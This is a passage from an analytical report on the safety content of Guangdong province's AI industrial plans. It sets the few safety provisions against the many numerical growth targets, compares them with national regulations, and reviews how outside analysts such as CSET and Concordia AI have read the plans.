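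The State Council's "AI+" opinions, *关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (August 2025), could affect filing more directly. In them, the State Council promises to "optimise" (优化) the system of safety assessment and filing, which could mean stricter tests, faster reviews or fewer cases that need review. The next item lists dangers that the 2024 Measures leave out, including opaque models, false output and algorithmic discrimination. It also calls for national systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

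A month later, TC260 had completed a guide to AI emergencies. It sorts incidents into four levels of severity and advises companies to form response teams, hold drills, and suspend or retrain a faulty model. Companies are also to notify regulators of significant incidents. The guide covers harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, but not loss of control.

Guangdong's plan to certify large models also depends on national standards work. MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) set a target of more than 50 new AI standards by 2026. It is dated ten days after the General Office issued the 2024 Measures. Safety and governance make up one of the system's seven parts. The part on large models includes methods for evaluating the models and the content they generate. A provincial certifier could use these methods instead of inventing its own tests.

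The most important policy for the industry department is the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which MIIT issued with the CAC and six other bodies. Its safety section calls for better protection of industrial models and training data, detection of deepfakes, and fewer false outputs. MIIT is also to write standards for grading AI by risk, evaluating it and handling emergencies in its own sector, and guidelines for companies to report and share risk information.

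Item 19 supports "local main oversight departments in exploring flexible governance mechanisms". In Guangdong, the main oversight department is most likely the industry department. The item could let it help supervise factory AI, much of which the Interim Measures do not cover. But MIIT does not define "flexible", so the department could use the item to try out new safety checks or to relax existing ones.

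## How much weight does safety carry beside growth, and what do outside analysts say?

The industry department may use that freedom to add checks or to relax them, depending partly on what its superiors reward. In China, officials tend to be rewarded for meeting the targets in policy plans. The 2024 Measures are the best place to compare growth with safety, because the General Office attached figures or dates to many of the items.

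### Counting the 45 items

Items can be counted by whether they concern the safety of AI itself and whether they have a target. An item concerns the safety of AI itself if it includes a step to make AI products less likely to cause harm, or to check whether they cause harm. Using AI to inspect food or monitor bridges does not qualify. An item has a target if it includes a figure or date to meet. The count excludes the headline goals in the opening chapter because they don't belong to any item.

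| Group | Items | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of AI itself | 40, 41 | 2 |
| Numerical target | 2–6, 10–19 | 15 |
| Deadline of 2027 without a figure | 1, 7–9 | 4 |
| Safety of AI itself and a target or deadline | None | 0 |

Item 39 includes a promise of "error correction" and could arguably count as a safety item. Including it would raise the safety total to three, but there would still be no overlap between the safety items and those with figures. Items 16 and 18 mention the safety of care equipment and the security of virtual reality, but their figures are for numbers of new products (1,500 care products and 3,000 virtual-reality devices and applications). In CSET's translation, the safety content of items 40 and 41 is three sentences long, or about 60 words out of more than 3,000.

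The lack of overlap between the safety items and the targets is weaker evidence than it looks. All the targets are in items 1 to 19, which cover technology, products and factories. None of the other 26 items has one, including those on schools, hospitals, funding and training. The closing chapter, which includes safety, has no targets on any subject. If the General Office had assigned its 19 targets to items at random, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance that neither of the two safety items got one.

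### The growth targets and the money

The province measures computing power in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion (10¹⁸) floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, per second. Forty EFLOPS is roughly the combined peak speed of 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips working with 16-bit numbers. The General Office did not specify the precision of the calculations, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers.

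| Target in the 2024 Measures | 2025 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Over 40 EFLOPS | Over 60 EFLOPS |
| Core AI industry | Over 300 billion yuan | Over 440 billion yuan |
| Application scenarios | – | Over 500 |
| AI phones produced | – | Over 100 million |
| AI computers produced | – | Over 30 million |

Both computing power and the core industry would have to grow by just over 20% a year between 2025 and 2027. The General Office did not define the "core" industry, but it must be fairly narrow, because the separate revenue target for smart home appliances, 1.9 trillion yuan, is more than four times the core industry target.

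The best-known figure for the 2025 Manufacturing Plan is 20 billion yuan of investment by 2027. Shenzhen Government Online credits the plan with this sum at the start of its report, but at the end it attributes the money to provincial state-owned companies. These companies earmarked it for AI projects as part of a five-year programme to double their investment in manufacturing, and they hope the related industry will pass 100 billion yuan. The 20 billion is therefore probably a spending goal for those companies, not a budget that the industry department could direct towards safety or anything else.

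According to China Daily (2025), the plan has four main parts: supplying key technology, spreading its use, building a support system and guaranteeing "factors" (inputs such as money, data and skilled workers). Safety could come under the support system, but the press accounts don't mention a safety budget or indicator. The 63 applications in the 2026 Application Plan are also about using AI, and HKTDC describes the goal as making Guangdong a national leader in applying it.

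The industry and finance departments' 2025 funding rules are the clearest evidence of where public money goes. Jiemian lists four kinds of spending: innovation centres, the development of strong companies, industrial demonstration projects, and open-source communities and other hubs. A national-level manufacturing innovation centre can recover up to 40% of the cost of new research equipment and software, capped at 50 million yuan. None of the four categories is for safety, although a centre could presumably use its grant to buy testing equipment.

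Guangdong's industrial AI grants address safety through the applicant's accident record and a signed pledge. By contrast, the industry department's advance notice requires a project's economic and social benefits to be "clear and quantified", and officials must be able to assess the project against them.

The national goals for AI in manufacturing also include figures for growth but not for safety. In MIIT's January 2026 opinions, the goals for 2027 include three to five general-purpose models in deep use, 100 industrial datasets, 500 typical application scenarios, 1,000 benchmark companies and a "comprehensive improvement" in safety governance. Still, MIIT put safety among its headline goals, unlike Guangdong's General Office in 2024.

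Without a numerical target for safety, nobody can show that officials have fallen behind on it, but not every target would help. A target for the number of certificates issued, for example, would reward lenient certifiers. Targets for the share of large models that an independent body has tested, or for how quickly companies report serious faults, would be more useful.

### Results so far

Progress on application scenarios is partly visible. The AI and robotics leading group office called its April 2025 list of 30 scenario types the first batch. On 27 April 2026, the province held its first conference to match suppliers of AI applications with customers and showed 23 practical cases from more than ten sectors, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong hosts first AI application matchmaking conference in Shenzhen* (2026).

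Neither number can be compared with the target of 500, because the General Office did not define what counts as one scenario. A "type" of scenario can cover hundreds of factories, while a "case" may be a single product. The conference was also a showcase, so its organisers had reason to choose successes. Neither event showed whether the province reached 40 EFLOPS and a core industry of 300 billion yuan in 2025, the first targets to fall due.

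The Hetao laboratory is the main visible result on safety. The promised standards for certifying large models had no deadline.

### How outside analysts read the plans

In its short introduction to the translation, CSET describes the 2024 Measures as "near-term AI industrial policy" and calls a 50% increase in computing power their main objective. It also lists chips, sensors, design software, Chinese-language datasets and domestic algorithms, but does not mention safety.

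CSET's phrase "main objective" overstates the place of computing power in the plan. Only three of the 45 items, 8 to 10, are mainly about computing power, and the plan's title is about spreading AI through other industries. CSET also leaves out schools, hospitals, courts and elder care, so readers can infer little about the plan from its omission of safety. CSET is an American research centre that studies technology and security, so it has its own reasons to focus on chips and computing power.

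Digital Policy Alert files the same document under "Design and testing standards", which suggests almost the opposite reading. But its summary, *Issued Measures for Enabling Various Industries with Artificial Intelligence in Guangdong Province*, covers chips, sensors, software and algorithms, and omits item 41, which covers standards. Perhaps the database had no better category for an industrial plan. Anyone using the database to count AI testing rules in China should leave this entry out.

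Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, has paid the most attention to the safety content of provincial plans. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) finds that these plans focus on development but contain safety measures that "could foreshadow national policies". It compares provinces in seven categories: alignment, early warning of risks, international cooperation, supervision before deployment, ethics, testing, and watermarking (marking content to show that AI produced it).

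The report came out on 14 May 2024, twelve days before the General Office issued the 2024 Measures, so its findings on Guangdong concern the 2023 Opinions. A newsletter written shortly after the Opinions appeared, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5*, describes what they contain:

- testing and evaluation of models
- support for AI security and watermarking technology
- supervision in three tiers, for high-, medium- and low-risk applications
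- early warning of risks and catastrophes from AGI
- safety norms, research on ethics and compatibility with international standards

These measures fit five of the seven categories, if compatibility with international standards counts as cooperation. The newsletter does not mention alignment or supervision before deployment in Guangdong. It reports that Guangdong had several safety measures that Shanghai's plan of the same month lacked, but that Shanghai went further on testing by proposing a national-level centre.

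The Chinese term behind "AGI", 通用人工智能, can mean either artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most tasks, or general-purpose AI such as today's chatbots. The province may therefore have had more ordinary dangers in mind than the English suggests. Even so, this is a much fuller set of safety measures than the General Office's 2024 Measures, produced six months later, which have no risk tiers, watermarking or early warning of dangers from AI itself. The General Office may have seen no need to repeat an existing document, or it may have cared more about applications.

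Xinhua's report on the 2023 Opinions focuses on chips and data and covers almost none of this. Press accounts of the 2025 Manufacturing Plan and the 2026 Application Plan could have similar gaps, so the lack of any mention of safety in them is poor evidence that the plans themselves omit it.

Later commentary contains little about Guangdong specifically. The local developments in *AI Safety in China* (2025), Concordia AI's review of 2024, are new safety laboratories in Shanghai and Beijing. None of the 12 headlines on Concordia AI's newsletter page from May to October 2026 mentions Guangdong, though the articles themselves may discuss it. Most of the headlines concern national regulators, talks with the United States, or the risks of new models.

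Other analysts write about local governments in general. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists local AI development policies among the key events of a "Go-Go Era" of rapid growth from 2017 to early 2020. That period ended before Guangdong issued any of its six plans. The law firm Morrison Foerster says Guangdong and other places followed Shanghai and Shenzhen in adopting policies to help their AI industries.

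Cheng and Lim (2025) argue in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* that central and local governments work with companies in a "subtle and collaborative approach". They reject the common view that Chinese AI policy is purely top-down. Guangdong's offer to let companies help write certification standards fits their account, though they discuss China as a whole.

### Do few safety passages mean low priority?

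The count may understate the priority the province gives safety. An official could argue that an industry plan is the wrong place to look, because regulating AI services is the CAC's job. Filing, which Concordia AI's review of 2024 compares to "a licensing regime", applies whether or not a plan mentions it. The count also covers only the AI industry plans, so it omits the support for filing in the province's digital government programme, which Southcn reported on.

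The reply is convincing for public chatbots but much weaker for factories, since much of their AI falls outside the Interim Measures. General workplace safety laws still apply there, but they were not written with AI in mind. An industry plan is a natural place to look for safety conditions for such AI.

The General Office also included items in the 2024 Measures for courts, police, food inspectors and environmental regulators, which are outside industry and have their own chains of command. If it could encourage courts to use AI, it could also have encouraged them to test AI systems first, without interfering with the CAC's powers.

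The 2023 Opinions are a plan for growing an industry, yet they include risk tiers and early warning, so the type of document does not explain why the 2024 Measures contain so little on safety. The Opinions also make it hard to argue that the province had ignored safety.

A deeper problem is that the inference treats safety and growth as competing for space. Concordia AI argues in its 2024 report that Chinese leaders don't see the two as competing and are pursuing both. Its evidence includes an essay by Yin Hejun, the science and technology minister, who called for equal emphasis on development and governance but also endorsed the idea that "development is the greatest security".

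The CAC has a stake in growth too. In an August 2024 interview described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, CAC director Zhuang Rongwen said China would strengthen its own large models and computing power, and also develop standards for safety testing and emergency response. The work of promoting AI and the work of restraining it are therefore not as neatly divided between two bodies as the official's reply implied.

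The count supports a narrower claim about incentives. Phones, robots and datasets have published targets that an official can miss, but certification has no measurable target, so an official can do nothing about it without falling short. This is true whichever body regulates chatbots.

### Are the plans trials for national rules?

Concordia AI's prediction that local measures could foreshadow national ones rests on a long-standing Chinese practice. A province or city tries out a policy, and the central government looks at the results and may then extend it to the whole country. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI adds in *AI Policy in China* that the national government must first see the local policy as successful. Ng counts Guangdong among six provincial-level governments with policies on AGI or large models.

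Showing that this has happened with a Guangdong provision would require a national rule that came later, resembles the provincial one and has some traceable link to it. Four provisions have national counterparts, but none clearly meets all three conditions.

| Guangdong provision | National counterpart | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking (2023 Opinions) | Draft labelling rules, September 2024 | National rules had required labels on synthetic media since January 2023 |
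| Risk tiers (2023 Opinions) | MIIT's planned standards for grading risk, January 2026 | The Interim Measures already provided for graded supervision in July 2023 |
| Early warning (2023 Opinions) | Risk monitoring in the Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | Similar aim, but no known link to Guangdong |
| Certification of large models (2024 Measures) | MIIT's guidelines for AI standards, June 2024 | Ten days apart, so officials must have drafted them at the same time |

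Early warning is the most likely of the four to have come from Guangdong. The revised law came almost two years after the 2023 Opinions. But monitoring a new technology for danger is such a general idea that national officials could easily have thought of it on their own.

There are also signs of influence in the other direction, from the central authorities to the province. The General Office began the 2024 Measures by saying it wrote them to implement decisions of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council. In July 2024 the Central Committee called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". The province's next plan, the 2025 AI and Robotics Measures, had more specific safety promises than the previous one. The timing is consistent with an instruction from the central authorities but doesn't prove there was one. The Hetao laboratory also opened a year or more after those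 in Shanghai and Beijing.

A policy trial also needs concrete measures whose results the central government can judge. Promises to "study" legislation or "support" watermarking produce no such results. Tiered supervision could produce them, but only once officials have sorted real applications into tiers and treated each tier differently.

Shenzhen's binding AI regulations are more likely than any of the provincial plans to have influenced national rules. The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress wrote risk-based supervision into them less than a year before the Interim Measures provided for graded supervision nationally. But the timing doesn't prove influence, because the European Commission had proposed sorting AI systems by risk in April 2021, and drafters in both Shenzhen and Beijing could have taken the idea from that proposal.
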